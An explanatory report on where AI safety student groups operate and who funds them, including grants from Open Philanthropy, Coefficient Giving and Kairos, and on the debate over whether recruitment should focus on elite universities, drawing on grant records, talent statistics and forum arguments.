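# The concentration of AI safety student recruitment at elite universities, and its critics

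## Campus AI safety groups and who funds them

AI safety is research and policy work to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, especially catastrophes. Since about 2022, donors worried about such catastrophes have funded student groups that introduce undergraduates and graduate students to the field and help some of them find work in it. The best-funded groups are at a few highly selective universities, where their backers think the money does the most good. Critics say that the groups' methods resemble conversion more than teaching, that organizers push students into risky career changes, and that recruiters miss able people who study elsewhere.

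Campus AI safety groups are student organizations that run courses, events and research projects. Their organizers are students or recent graduates, paid or unpaid. Many of the early groups were clubs for effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and act on the most effective ways to do good. EA clubs and AI safety groups now have different funders, and evidence about one kind of group does not necessarily apply to the other.

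### An ordinary semester

Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative is one campus group whose organizers publish figures about it. Gaurav Sett founded it in 2022. Students run it through a ten-member board, with a few faculty advisers, according to an April 2026 Georgia Tech news story.

The core of the program is the introductory fellowship, a reading and discussion course that lasts several weeks and is led by a student facilitator. Despite the name, it is usually unpaid. Many groups started with the AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum, which Richard Ngo, a researcher at OpenAI, put together in January 2021. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people.) Each week, participants met in groups of four to six for an hour and a half and spent another two and a half hours on readings and exercises. They began with machine learning and the case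 for existential risk, went on to technical proposals for making AI systems do what people want, and finished with careers in the field.

Georgia Tech's version lasts six weeks and is offered as a technical course and a policy course. In the fall of 2025, the Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative (2026) received 150 applications for the technical course and 94 for the policy course, and admitted about 58 and 22 people. In the spring, fewer people applied and it admitted most of them, 68 of 88 for the technical course and 21 of 27 for the policy course. Of the 244 fall applicants, 67 were not students.

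By the end, the technical discussion groups had kept about half their participants and the policy groups about 85%. The organizers say many participants stopped coming or stopped reading, while others were extremely engaged. Admissions figures therefore overstate how many people a group reaches in any depth. The organizers are now moving the curriculum away from technical papers and towards strategy and the case for working on AI safety.

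The groups also run smaller activities alongside the fellowship. The Georgia Tech group held eight talks by outside speakers over the year, and a typical spring talk drew about 45 people in person. A paper discussion for graduate students drew about eight. Organizers took promising members to Washington and to a conference in Berkeley. Other groups hold off-campus retreats where students spend time with working researchers.

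Research projects have proved harder to run. In 2025, *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* reported that the Georgia Tech organizers had long struggled to find qualified mentors because no professor there was actively interested in the topic. They began pairing faculty with experienced organizers, put out a call that more than 30 students answered, and had six projects running that summer. In their account the following year, they expected only two of six member projects to produce publishable work, mostly because the participants and the organizers managing them lacked time. The university credits members with 13 papers at top conferences over two years. The two accounts are compatible if members do much of their research in faculty laboratories or outside programs.

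The organizers call 2025–26 an outlier year, with more than 15 members placed in paid fellowships or full-time jobs.

### Why donors pay for students

Donors and recruiters call this work of bringing people into a field and training them "field-building" or "capacity-building". The standard argument for it is that recruiting others can multiply one person's contribution. Asya Bergal makes grants for this work at Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of this recruitment, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. In 2026 she argued roughly that you would nearly double your lifetime contribution if you spent some time getting an equally talented friend to do AI safety research for a whole career, instead of spending that time on the research yourself.

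Bergal rightly calls this the naive case. It depends on how good your own research would have been and how easily you can change the plans of someone as able as you. For the second premise, she relies partly on surveys of people in or near the field, a quarter of whom named a university group among their main influences. The argument also assumes that the recruit would not have found the field anyway. If the recruit would have entered it a year later without help, the recruiter has added only a year of work.

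Students are an obvious target for recruitment because many have not yet settled on a career. Some organizers also think they can achieve more by recruiting others than by working on the problem themselves. Yixiong Hao, a third-year student who co-directs the Georgia Tech group, told the university that he could do little directly in the next three to five years and had "higher leverage in convincing smart people to work on neglected problems."

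Many people who fund campus AI safety groups expect AI to match humans at most intellectual tasks fairly soon, but a first-year student may need years of training before doing anything useful. Kairos, the nonprofit that now funds and advises most of these groups, considered redirecting much of its effort because of this concern. It originally estimated that its most promising participants would need one to three years to have an impact. Kairos (2026) now puts the figure at five to nine months and gives this as a reason to expand its work with students. The estimate covers only the people Kairos rates highest, perhaps the top 30% of the group organizers it supports, though Kairos concedes that it is hard to say precisely who qualifies. Because of this narrow scope, and because Kairos made the estimate itself, it is weak evidence about ordinary members of campus groups.

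### From EA clubs to AI safety groups

EA clubs appeared on campuses before AI safety groups did. In 2022 there were more than 80 EA groups at universities around the world, while only about 16 university groups of any kind ran substantial AI safety activities. Most of those 16 were EA clubs that had added a course or reading group on AI. By November of that year, the number of groups running substantial AI safety activities had risen to about 30.

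Organizers soon noticed that AI safety attracted students who had not been involved in effective altruism (EA) clubs. Georgia Tech's EA club, which students started in August 2021, taught AGI Safety Fundamentals to 33 people in spring 2022, and about 30 of them were new to the club.

Dedicated AI safety groups formed around the same time, often with the same people. One student whose story Asya Bergal collected found no formal AI safety group when he arrived at Harvard, only seven to ten people who met weekly in a dining hall to talk about existential risk. He later became director of the Harvard AI Safety Team. At Berkeley, the EA group and a new AI safety group shared a grant of about $39,000 for 2022–23 from the EA Infrastructure Fund, a grantmaker within the EA movement. Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley's EA group & new AI Safety group 22-23 funding* lists the grant as covering food, marketing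 and the lead organizer's salary. Students at MIT and Stanford also set up groups with "AI safety" in their names.

Open Philanthropy encouraged the split. In August 2022, its employees Bergal and Claire Zabel explained why they wanted to fund groups outside EA. Zabel's reasoning was partly a criticism of her own side. Most people then working on risks to the long-term future had come to the subject through EA philosophy, so they recruited others the same way. She thought someone new to the evidence about AI would find that approach strange and would simply tell relevant people about AI. Most people already agree that human extinction would be terrible, without needing a special moral theory. EA was also associated with global poverty and cost-effectiveness, which did not obviously help in recruiting for AI safety.

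A student can therefore join an AI safety group without accepting EA, and some criticisms of EA clubs don't apply to AI safety groups. But the two were never fully separate, because the same funder paid for both and several AI safety groups grew directly out of EA clubs.

### Who has paid, and why the funder kept changing

Until 2022, much of the money for EA student groups came through the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a nonprofit that supports the EA movement. Its focus universities program paid and advised organizers on selected campuses. CEA ended the program in 2022, and its head of groups wrote that the team had tried to serve too many kinds of group at once. Organizers at the focus universities had also rated CEA's services as only about 85% as valuable as the average service they received. CEA referred organizers who wanted to be paid to Open Philanthropy.

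Open Philanthropy had just launched its University Organizer Fellowship. Despite its name, this was a grant program for people running student groups, and it offered no mentoring. It paid for organizers' time and group expenses at any university, for groups on EA, AI safety, rationality and related topics. By August 2022 Open Philanthropy had evaluated 78 organizers and offered money to 47. Bergal wanted organizers who cared about the truth and understood their subject. She thought ambitious organizers with a weak grasp of it were a particular risk, since they could misrepresent important ideas to more people.

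The grant page for Open Philanthropy's *University Organizer Fellowship* lists a total of $6,798,374 for 2022 to 2024. It names well over 100 places, from Harvard and Oxford to Hunter College, the University of Nigeria and Lupane State University, but it does not give the amount for each, so it does not show how much went to the most selective universities. The page also does not separate EA groups from AI safety groups, so the $6.8 million is only an upper limit on what AI safety groups received through this program.

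At the end of 2024, Open Philanthropy handed responsibility for EA groups back to CEA. Open Philanthropy (2024) explained that making grants to student groups well takes a lot of staff effort, and that its team now had other areas to cover. CEA already ran mentoring and retreats for EA organizers, so it knew them better than a grantmaker could. Open Philanthropy kept responsibility for AI safety groups but stopped offering stipends to undergraduate organizers of any group. CEA (2024) expected to make more grants for EA group expenses, such as food and retreats, and left open whether it would pay part-time organizers.

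On July 22, 2025, Open Philanthropy closed its program for student groups and passed most of its work with AI safety groups to Kairos. It had wanted to hand off its small grants where possible but had previously seen no clear candidate to take on the AI safety groups. It also thought that organizers needed more active support than it had given them. Kairos had started in mid-2024 and already ran a mentoring program for these organizers. Open Philanthropy had backed that kind of work with a grant of $886,285, which it describes in *Kairos Project AI Safety University Group Support*.

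Open Philanthropy said at both transfers that it had not changed its mind about the value of student groups, and later spending supports this, at least for AI safety. Coefficient Giving funds Kairos, so the handover did not bring in a new donor, but it did change who picks the organizers. Kairos now makes most of those choices, although organizations with full-time staff can still ask Coefficient Giving directly for money to run student programs.

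### What Pathfinder offers

Kairos supports campus groups through the Pathfinder Fellowship, which is for organizers and is separate from the introductory fellowships that organizers run for other students. Applicants must help lead an AI safety group, or plan to found one, at a university anywhere in the world. Effective altruism groups cannot apply. Topaz, a co-director of Kairos, adds that applicants must know enough to explain the main worries about AI to a beginner.

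Under terms Kairos announced in July 2025, each group initially gets $500. Organizers then draft a budget with a mentor's help, and Kairos provides longer-term funding based on it. The money covers expenses such as meals, rooms and merchandise. Groups that are not legal entities receive it through their fiscal sponsor, the nonprofit Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. Their organizers get a card with a spending limit instead of a payment into their own bank accounts. Selected graduate students may also receive a stipend. Kairos said at the time that it would fund groups at about the same level as Open Philanthropy had.

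The mentors are experienced organizers who have typically run a group for at least a year. In the first round of its *Pathfinder Fellowship*, Kairos asked them for three weekly one-hour calls, followed by less frequent meetings. Organizers who need money but no mentor can apply year-round for a separate Pathfinder Support Grant, though newcomers will usually have to complete the fellowship first.

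Applications for the latest Pathfinder round, for fall 2026, closed on July 28. Kairos' *Apply for Pathfinder Fall '26!* (2026) listed decisions by August 3 and a first event on August 7. Organizers apply individually, submitting written answers and a recording of two spoken ones. The program has grown from 15 organizers a semester to more than 100. Kairos' job advertisement *Head of Groups* (2026) reports nearly 100 groups in the network, up from a few dozen, and $9.5 million to support them over the next two years. The nonprofit is considering full-time regional organizers, residencies for the best student organizers, and new groups at strong universities it does not yet reach. It already funds the AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which looks for students willing to found groups on campuses that have none.

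Kairos has raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years, but that money covers all its work, including research mentoring, workshops and a planned incubator for new organizations. If the $9.5 million for student groups comes out of that sum, they get less than a fifth of it. Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team gave away over $150 million in 2025, mostly for work on AI. Asya Bergal's list of some of its biggest grantees includes MATS (a selective program that places early-career people with AI safety mentors), CEA, the career advice organization 80,000 Hours and Constellation, a research center in Berkeley. University groups appear near the end of the list.

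Spread evenly over two years, $9.5 million is $4.75 million a year, or about 3% of what the capacity-building team gave in 2025. This percentage only roughly estimates the groups' share, because the years differ and some student programs get grants directly. The yearly amount is about twice the average for the old University Organizer Fellowship, which also covered EA groups, though the newer figure may include the cost of mentoring.

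## How concentrated the recruitment is

People who call AI safety recruitment concentrated can mean four things, any of which can be true without the others. Elite universities may have most of the campus groups, get most of the money, supply most of the participants, or have educated most of the people AI safety organizations later hire.

How concentrated recruitment appears depends on whether one counts groups, money, participants or hires. If every highly selective university in the United States had a group but donors gave most of their money to two of those groups, the groups would be evenly spread across these universities while the funding would be concentrated. Money and participants can also be distributed differently, because a grant to an office near Harvard may pay for visitors from other campuses, and an online program can take students who have no group nearby. Where researchers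 studied is poor evidence of where recruiters have worked, because employers would probably hire many graduates of selective universities even if no campus group existed.

How concentrated the recruitment looks also depends on the definition of "elite". A university ranked 80th in the country counts as elite under a top-100 cutoff but not under a top-30 one.

### Where the groups are

In *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders* (July 16, 2026), Chin and Rodskog, who lead the AI Safety Seeding Initiative, counted AI safety groups at 37 of the top 100 US universities. They also estimated that about 200,000 students attend top-30 universities without a group, though only a small fraction of those students would ever join one.

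The AI Safety Seeding Initiative used what it calls a "manually compiled dataset", and its announcement does not name the ranking behind "top 100" and "top 30". The announcement lists 36 priority schools that lack a group, of which 25 are universities and 11 are small colleges such as Williams, Swarthmore and Spelman. Since 63 of the top 100 have no group, the list must omit at least 38 of them, which rules out an exact figure for each part of the ranking.

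By a rough estimate, groups are probably two or three times as common in the top 30 universities as in the rest of the top 100. Nine universities on the list usually place in or near the top 30 of the U.S. News ranking: Duke, Penn, Johns Hopkins, Vanderbilt, Notre Dame, Emory, North Carolina, Southern California and NYU. If those nine were the only top-30 universities without a group, 21 of the top 30 would have one (70%), against 16 of the other 70 (23%). The nine would need to average about 22,000 students each to make up the 200,000, which is plausible. The Initiative may have used another ranking, but even if twelve of the top 30 had no group, the shares would be 60% and 27%.

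Groups cluster at the top universities, with some surprising gaps, such as Duke and Johns Hopkins. A group usually starts because a student on campus already knows about AI safety and is willing to do the work, and even a very selective university may not have such a student. It would be hard to argue that donors deliberately passed over Duke or Johns Hopkins as not elite enough.

Groups also shut down. By early August, Hazem (2026) was looking for people to help restart the one at Penn, and credited the Initiative with prompting the effort. Several schools that now lack a group are places where the main funder, Open Philanthropy, had already supported student organizers. It did so at some point between 2022 and 2024 at nine schools on the priority list, including Penn, Duke, Vanderbilt, Williams and Harvey Mudd. Some of those organizers may have run EA clubs, which would not count as AI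 safety groups even if they were still meeting.

Counting groups gives a handful of people reading papers together the same weight as an organization with dozens of course members and several research projects. Chin and Rodskog themselves caution that a group's impact depends on its quality. They name the groups at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Boston University as strong ones outside the highest tier of universities.

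The count also leaves out other countries. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative said it started with the United States because its capacity was limited, its organizers knew American campuses, and the country is very important for AI. It expects to expand abroad. Kairos has nearly 100 groups in its worldwide network. Even if all 37 American groups in the count belong to that network, about 60 others are either abroad or at American institutions outside the top 100. A list of leading American universities therefore misses most of the groups. This doesn't show that recruitment reaches far beyond elite universities, because some of those 60 groups are surely at places as selective as any in the American top 30.

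### Where the money goes

In October 2024, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $1,170,000 for the operating costs of two groups, Harvard's AI Safety Student Team and MIT AI Alignment. As Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* records, the money went to the organization of that name, which supports both groups. (Good Ventures is a foundation that pays for much of what Open Philanthropy recommends.)

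In 2025, Open Philanthropy told applicants that student groups commonly requested $2,000 to $10,000 a year for expenses. The Harvard and MIT grant, if split evenly, comes to $585,000 per group, or 58 to 290 times a common yearly request.

That ratio overstates the gap, perhaps by a lot. Good Ventures doesn't say what period the grant covers. If the two groups spent it over two years, the ratio would halve, to between 29 and 146.

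Staff costs may matter even more. The small requests cover food, room rentals and promotional materials, while "operating costs" can include salaries. In autumn 2025, Kairos advertised a full-time generalist job at $90,000 to $150,000. A $90,000 salary would cover a year's expenses for nine groups spending $10,000 each. If the Harvard and MIT groups had even a few professional staff, salaries could account for much of the difference.

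Ordinary groups need labor too, but their expense requests do not include it. Open Philanthropy paid graduate organizers separately, typically at $25 to $32 an hour in the United States. A graduate student working ten hours a week for 30 weeks would have received $7,500 to $9,600, nearly as much as the top of the common expense range. Open Philanthropy also noted that some larger groups needed more than $10,000.

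Comparing averages is fairer. Open Philanthropy's University Organizer Fellowship spent $6.8 million from 2022 to 2024 across 135 listed places, a few of them listed twice. That is about $50,000 per place, including pay for organizers. Kairos reported in autumn 2025 that it had distributed more than $1.4 million in grants to support a network of nearly 100 groups, or roughly $14,000 per group.

| What an ordinary group asked for or received | Amount | $585,000 as a multiple |
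|---|---|---|
| Common expense request, low end (Open Philanthropy) | $2,000 a year | about 290 |
| Common expense request, high end (Open Philanthropy) | $10,000 a year | about 58 |
| Average grant money per group in the network (Kairos) | about $14,000, period not stated | about 42 |
| Average per listed place, 2022–24 (Open Philanthropy) | about $50,000 over three years | about 12 |

The last row is the most cautious comparison, because it includes organizers' pay and compares three years of ordinary funding with a grant that may have covered only one. It also includes EA groups, and it doesn't show how unevenly Open Philanthropy divided the money among the 135 places. Even so, the Harvard and MIT groups received more than ten times as much. Their single grant was also more than four-fifths as large as the total Kairos reported distributing to its network.

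Open Philanthropy also gave the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative $387,741 for outreach and education, part of which supported the Harvard and MIT groups. It made another grant of $550,000 for AI safety education and outreach to Harvard students. Together with the October 2024 grant, that makes about $2.1 million, equal to 31% of what the University Organizer Fellowship spent worldwide in three years. The $2.1 million is an upper limit on what reached Harvard and MIT students, because the smallest grant also covered other programs.

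Berkeley's student group also received a large grant, $227,000 according to Good Ventures. That is about 23 times the high end of the common yearly request, though the period this grant covers is also unclear.

Some money that appears to go to elite campuses pays for people from elsewhere. Open Philanthropy gave the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative another $78,000 for a multi-day workshop for organizers of university AI groups. Longterm Wiki's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* lists $140,000 for a three-day conference that members of the Harvard group ran for researchers, public intellectuals and policymakers. Adding these sums to the budgets of the Harvard and MIT groups would overstate what the donor spent on students there.

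The same caution applies to research fellowships based at or near universities. In May 2025, Good Ventures recorded $350,000 for a summer fellowship at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and $244,728 for a fellowship program at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory. Both train people for research and neither is a campus group, so including them would raise the total for elite universities without showing that student groups there received more.

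Donors have also made grants of this kind outside elite American universities. Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Argentina* lists a $77,000 grant for a six-month scholarship program at the University of Buenos Aires, which matched students with established researchers there. The grant is several times what most student groups request in a year.

All of this evidence comes from individual grants and broad averages. Kairos publishes totals for its programs, but neither it nor Open Philanthropy gives amounts by university. Even a breakdown from Kairos would be incomplete, because Open Philanthropy did not transfer every AI safety group to Kairos, and groups with full-time staff are the most likely to have large grants from elsewhere. Nobody outside these organizations can therefore calculate what share of the money goes to the top ten or top 30 universities. The public record supports the narrower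 claim that a few groups at very selective universities have received grants many times larger than an ordinary group's budget.

### Where participants study

No one publishes a count of campus group members by university. The nearest substitute is the number of organizers Kairos supports through its Pathfinder Fellowship, which had 65 fellows at 51 universities in 11 countries in fall 2025.

Those numbers allow little clustering. If each of the 51 universities had at least one fellow, 14 fellows remain, so at most 14 universities had more than one. If the United States was one of the 11 countries, at least ten of the universities were in other countries, so at most 41 were in the United States.

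Pathfinder's predecessor, the Fieldbuilder Support Program, had supported organizers at just over 35 universities by the time Kairos last described it. Pathfinder reached 51 in one semester. Kairos has not released a new count of universities or countries since then, although the number of organizers has kept rising. It described its network as "nearly 100" groups in both autumn 2025 and 2026, so some of the new organizers may be on campuses it already served.

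A program can reach many countries and still recruit mainly from elite universities if it chooses the most selective ones in each country. Former participants whom Kairos quotes on the Pathfinder website studied at Cornell, Chicago, Oxford, Durham, Turin and the Fundação Getulio Vargas in Brazil. Kairos chose these testimonials, so they don't show what share of all participants attended elite universities, but half of them come from universities that almost anyone would call elite.

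The number of organizers is also an imperfect measure of the number of members. An organizer at Georgia Tech, where the group admitted about 80 people in one semester, counts the same as an organizer whose reading group has five members. Participants are more concentrated than organizers if the largest groups are at the most selective universities, but may be less concentrated if the largest groups are at big public universities. Attendance figures from a few dozen groups would show which is true. Most groups presumably have these figures, but few publish them.

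Students without a group on campus can apply to other programs, such as SPAR, a part-time research program also run by Kairos that pairs early-career people with mentors online. In fall 2025, SPAR had 309 participants in 55 countries. That was five times as many countries as Pathfinder, but SPAR also had almost five times as many people, which may explain most of the difference. SPAR accepts professionals as well as students, and Kairos does not report where the students are enrolled.

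Online programs change what the figure of 200,000 students means. A student at Duke or Notre Dame who already knows about AI safety can apply to SPAR without anyone founding a group there, though someone who has never heard of the field is unlikely to apply. Kairos (2026) reports 6,000 applications for the latest SPAR round and expects to accept well over 500 people, so perhaps only one applicant in eleven or twelve will get in.

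Kairos offers its more intensive support to fewer people. It has run workshops in the San Francisco Bay Area for "top university organizers", which could mean the best organizers or organizers at the best universities. Between June and November 2026, it expects to hold six in-person workshops for about 30 people each. Kairos does not say which universities its invitees attend, but if most come from elite ones, its recruitment could be broad at the introductory stage and much narrower by the time students meet people who might hire them.

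## The argument for concentrating on a few universities

People were arguing about elite universities before most AI safety groups existed, so the published case for favoring them mostly concerns EA clubs. Much of it carries over to AI safety groups. It has five premises:

- A few people produce most of the valuable work.
- Selective admission gathers those people at a small number of universities.
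- A group works better with many of them in one place, near relevant faculty and employers.
- A prestigious degree opens doors to influential jobs.
- Skilled organizers are scarce, so they should work where each hour yields the most.

Even if all five claims are true, the next grant may do more good at a non-elite university, depending on how much recruiters have already done at the elite ones.

### Why CEA chose focus universities

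In 2021 CEA restricted its grants for paid university organizers to a list of focus universities. It chose them mainly because they had produced many highly influential graduates, such as Nobel Prize winners, politicians and major philanthropists. It also gave some weight to rankings, the local EA group's record and plans, and whether the region's global influence was growing fast. CEA limited the list instead of hiring more staff to cover more places because it wanted to try intensive support on a small scale first. Organizers elsewhere could apply to the EA Infrastructure Fund.

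That fall CEA launched its Campus Specialist program, which offered full-time jobs at the focus universities, and argued at more length for concentrating on them. It quoted Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy, who thought top universities might be the best place in the world for EA recruitment. She reasoned that they bring together many gifted people, and many who will become very influential, for several years at the age when people take on new values and career plans.

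CEA also had evidence from a survey in which Open Philanthropy questioned 217 people it expected to have especially valuable careers, judged by their effect on the long-term future. By the survey's point system, the EA groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard accounted for 40% to 55% of the impact of all groups of any kind. That share is striking, but it doesn't account for the groups' resources. If those four groups also had a large share of the members, money and organizers' time, they may have done no better per hour than other groups.

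CEA's estimate of an organizer's value has a different problem, which is that it would also justify hiring organizers at ordinary universities. CEA hoped a strong Campus Specialist would help create about ten people a year in high-impact careers. It valued each career at $2 million a year, or about $80 million in present value for the ten, before subtracting people who would have done such work anyway. The starting salary in the United States was $66,900 to $80,000. An organizer who achieved a tenth as much at an ordinary university would still produce $8 million, about a hundred times the salary. If four out of five recruits would have done such work anyway, the value would still be 20 times the salary. So on CEA's own numbers, only a shortage of good organizers, not their cost, could justify staying away from ordinary universities.

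### How much talent elite universities hold

*Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2024) looks at where 2,125 winners of major science prizes studied as undergraduates. Each had won at least one of 126 prizes between 2010 and 2023. Among alumni of ten leading universities, including Harvard, MIT and Oxford, about one in 4,150 had won. That rate gives about 196 winners among the 813,481 alumni in the sample, or 9% of all 2,125 winners. The true share could be higher, because the sample covers students who enrolled between 1980 and 2009 and may leave out older winners.

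Ten of the world's many thousands of universities therefore educated roughly a tenth of the winners, which is a very high concentration. But a recruiter who visited only those ten would have missed about nine winners in ten.

Prizes are a poor test of whether a few people do most of the valuable work, because committees would award the same number however close the runners-up came. Some participants in the forum debates about EA recruitment assume that the best people achieve 1,000 times as much as the average, but they offer little evidence for that figure. AI safety organizations also need engineers, managers and policy staff, and output in those jobs may vary much less from person to person than it does in mathematics.

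Awards in computer science are more relevant to AI safety. In *Buhl's Quick takes*, Buhl (2022) looked at the 32 people who had won the Turing Award, the field's highest honor, over 20 years. Six had been undergraduates at a top-ten US university, three at Oxford or Cambridge, sixteen at other American universities, and seven at other universities abroad. Buhl concluded that this concentration justified a considerable focus on top US universities, at least for recruiters looking for exceptionally successful people. It is hard to read these figures as support for an exclusive focus, since half the winners came from American universities outside the top ten.

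Some of the difference between universities disappears when one counts high-scoring students instead of comparing average scores. *Most Ivy-smart students aren't at Ivy-tier schools*, a 2022 post, points out that the 75th-percentile SAT score at the University of Maryland equals the 25th-percentile score at Harvard. Maryland has roughly 30,000 undergraduates and Harvard roughly 7,000, so about 7,500 Maryland students (a quarter) and 5,250 Harvard students (three-quarters) are above that score. By this measure Maryland has more high-scoring students, but they are much more thinly spread. The post also cites admissions records from one affluent high school, where each of five top universities rejected most of the best scorers who applied. Its guess is that only about 35% of such students would get into at least one of the five.

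SAT scores don't separate the very best students, however, because thousands of people score close to the maximum every year. One reader who objected to *Most Ivy-smart students aren't at Ivy-tier schools* knew about 40 people who had attended olympiad training camps or been finalists in research contests. All but one or two were at top-ten universities. These are one person's acquaintances, but the pattern makes sense because admissions officers look for national achievements that test scores don't capture. Another reader checked the 22 Fields medalists in mathematics since 2002. One had studied at an elite American university, and the other 21 had studied abroad.

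Recruiters who want the rarest talent have better filters than university admission. In Agarwal and colleagues' data, medalists from the five main international science olympiads were about ten times as likely to win a major prize as alumni of the ten leading universities. Gold medalists in mathematics were 70 times as likely, with about one in 56 winning a major prize. Olympiads are imperfect filters too. Biology medalists won no prizes, fewer than one in ten mathematics contestants have been women, and many able students never hear of the contests. Still, a recruiter who believes that a handful of people matter most should perhaps look for those people directly, wherever they study.

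### A worked example

Suppose recruiters care about a single measure of ability that follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. In the reference population, about one person in 740 is more than three standard deviations (a measure of spread) above the mean, and about one in 32,000 is more than four.

In a hypothetical example, an elite university has 6,000 students, who average 1.5 standard deviations above the reference mean, and a large public university has 40,000, who average 0.5 above it. Ability at each follows a bell curve with the same spread as the reference population. A student three standard deviations above the reference mean is therefore 1.5 above the average at the elite university and 2.5 above the average at the public one. About 6.7% of the elite university's students exceed that level, or about 401 people, compared with 0.62% of the public university's, or about 248.

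| Standard deviations above the reference mean | One elite university | One large public university | Five large public universities |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 2 | about 1,850 | about 2,670 | about 13,360 |
| More than 3 | about 401 | about 248 | about 1,240 |
| More than 4 | about 37 | about 9 | about 47 |

The elite university's advantage grows as the bar rises. Its students are about 11 times as likely as the public university's to be above three standard deviations, and about 27 times as likely to be above four. An organizer who talked to 300 randomly chosen students would meet about 20 who were above three at the elite university and two at the public one. A donor who can fund only one organizer would therefore do better to start at the elite university. But five public universities together have three times as many students above three standard deviations as the elite university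 does, and they still have more above four.

The result is sensitive to the assumed spread of ability. If ability at the public university were 20% more spread out, perhaps because it runs a selective honors program alongside ordinary admission, a single public university would have about 744 students above three and 71 above four, more than the elite university at both levels.

The SAT scores, by contrast, suggest a wider gap between the universities than the example assumed. In a bell curve, the 75th percentile is 0.67 standard deviations above the average and the 25th is 0.67 below it. If Maryland's 75th percentile matches Harvard's 25th, their averages are about 1.35 standard deviations apart, not 1.0. With that gap, five public universities would have about 440 students above three, slightly more than the elite university, but only about 12 above four, a third of its number. So the example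 can show why density and total numbers give different answers, but whether the elite university or the public ones have more students at the far end of the curve depends on the assumptions.

A demanding course on AI attracts students who like that kind of work, and an application form filters them further, so organizers don't end up with a random sample of the campus. Large universities may have already done much of this sorting through their honors colleges. One commenter on CEA's Campus Specialist announcement said that Penn State's honors college had SAT scores similar to Princeton's and about half as many undergraduates. Another noted that Goldman Sachs had started recruiting at a public honors college in New York, which the bank's chief executive attributed to naked self-interest.

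### The forum debate about size

Lemien (2022), in *Should EA shift away (a bit) from elite universities?*, argued from student numbers for recruiting at large universities. Eight EA groups at the eight Ivy League universities could reach about 63,000 undergraduates, while eight groups at the most populous universities in the U.S. News top 50, such as Ohio State and the University of Texas at Austin, could reach about 287,000. Lemien called this a rough idea that had taken 30 minutes to write up. The post proposed a modest shift, perhaps to 60% of resources for the Ivy League if it was receiving 80%, and a trial at a couple of populous universities for a few years.

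Marcel D replied by describing the EA group he had founded at the University of Mississippi in 2019. He spent five to ten hours a week on it for most of a semester. He put up fliers, spoke to classes with 150 to 200 students in total and got free pizza from the university, but he couldn't find a co-organizer or keep attendance up into the second semester. Organizers at more prestigious universities told him that students came with little encouragement and sometimes volunteered to help. He guessed that such students were five to twenty times as common there. He also argued that a club at a university five times as large won't reach five times as many people, because it competes with more organizations and its founder doesn't know five times as many students.

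The eight large universities have 4.6 times as many undergraduates as the Ivy League, so the Ivy League has more interested students in total only if they are more than 4.6 times as common there. Marcel's range is above that, but he was comparing elite universities with middling ones like Mississippi. Lemien's eight were all in the top 50, so the difference is probably smaller. Marcel also agreed that some universities with more than 30,000 undergraduates would be good places to organize. His own group was a poor test, because the pandemic arrived the semester after he founded it and he had a thesis to write.

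By the end, the two held similar positions. Lemien conceded that bigger was not always better and suggested that outreach might go to the top 30, 50 or 80 universities instead of the top ten. Pinsent (2023), in *What's the justification for EA being so elitist?*, accepted that one would want smarter people if all else were equal, but argued that it was not. His example was a $50,000 scholarship for high school students, money that could have reached a broader group.

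### What a group gains from its surroundings

Marcel's difficulty in finding a co-organizer is the best evidence in the debate that the number of interested students on a campus matters. A club needs someone to take over when its founder graduates, and an interested student is more likely to stay if a few others turn up. Faculty matter too, at least for research, and Georgia Tech's trouble finding mentors shows that even a strong technical university may lack the right ones. This is a reason to choose campuses by department rather than by overall ranking, since the two are only loosely related.

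In 2023, the organizers of a meeting of EA leaders, including Justen, Base and Li of CEA, sent a survey to 54 AI safety experts and received 19 replies. A majority agreed that the top 20 universities should have separate student groups for EA and AI safety, but respondents were uncertain whether the top 100 should.

The question was whether to have one club or two, so the answers don't show expert support for concentrating on elite universities. A person could favor a single combined club at the 80th-ranked university and still think it well worth funding. The uncertainty about the top 100 may reflect doubt that those campuses have enough interested students or organizers to sustain two clubs. That would fit the view that groups need a certain density, but the published summary doesn't include reasons for the answers.

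The survey's sample is weak. Justen and colleagues warn that it represents experts whom experienced CEA staff know well, and that people filled in the survey quickly. The same respondents said the field most needed more information security experts, followed by academics in machine learning or computer science and promising doctoral students in machine learning.

### What prestige buys

CEA's main criterion, a record of influential graduates, doesn't show whether Harvard admits people who would have become influential anywhere or makes them influential through its prestige and network. The distinction hardly matters to a recruiter, because if Harvard graduates end up with power, it is useful to persuade some of them to care about AI safety.

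The size of the advantage depends on the occupation, and the available figures are mostly about business. Fortune (2021) reported on research by the investor Ali Tamaseb into more than 200 American startups worth at least $1 billion. Equal numbers of their chief executives had attended top-ten universities and universities outside the global top 100. Top-ten graduates still had much better odds, because there are vastly more graduates from outside the top 100. Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *Which Undergraduate Schools Are Most Likely To Produce A Unicorn Founder?* covers a later analysis of 1,404 such companies. Yale had the highest odds ratio of the top universities, at 2.0, when the comparison group was founders who had already raised venture capital. Much of the benefit of prestige may come earlier, in helping people raise that money.

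None of this evidence measures who gets hired at government ministries or AI companies, where a famous degree could matter more. Such a degree may be an advantage in policy work, but this is less clear in technical research, where others can inspect a person's results.

Recruiting people who will become very powerful magnifies mistakes as well as successes. During the 2022 debate, Minh Nguyen, who partly sympathized with the elite focus, observed that about 80% of EA's funding came from the work of two men, Dustin Moskovitz of Harvard and Sam Bankman-Fried of MIT. Three months later, Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange collapsed, and a jury eventually convicted him of fraud.

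### Where the next dollar does most

CEA based its argument on a shortage of good organizers. But most organizers are students, and a student at Ohio State can't choose to run a group at Stanford. CEA also said that people did this work best at the university they had attended, because they knew its culture, professors and other clubs. The advice to send organizers where each hour of their work achieves the most therefore applies to graduates who are willing to move and to the staff who support groups. A student who doesn't run a group at an ordinary university will usually do something other than organizing.

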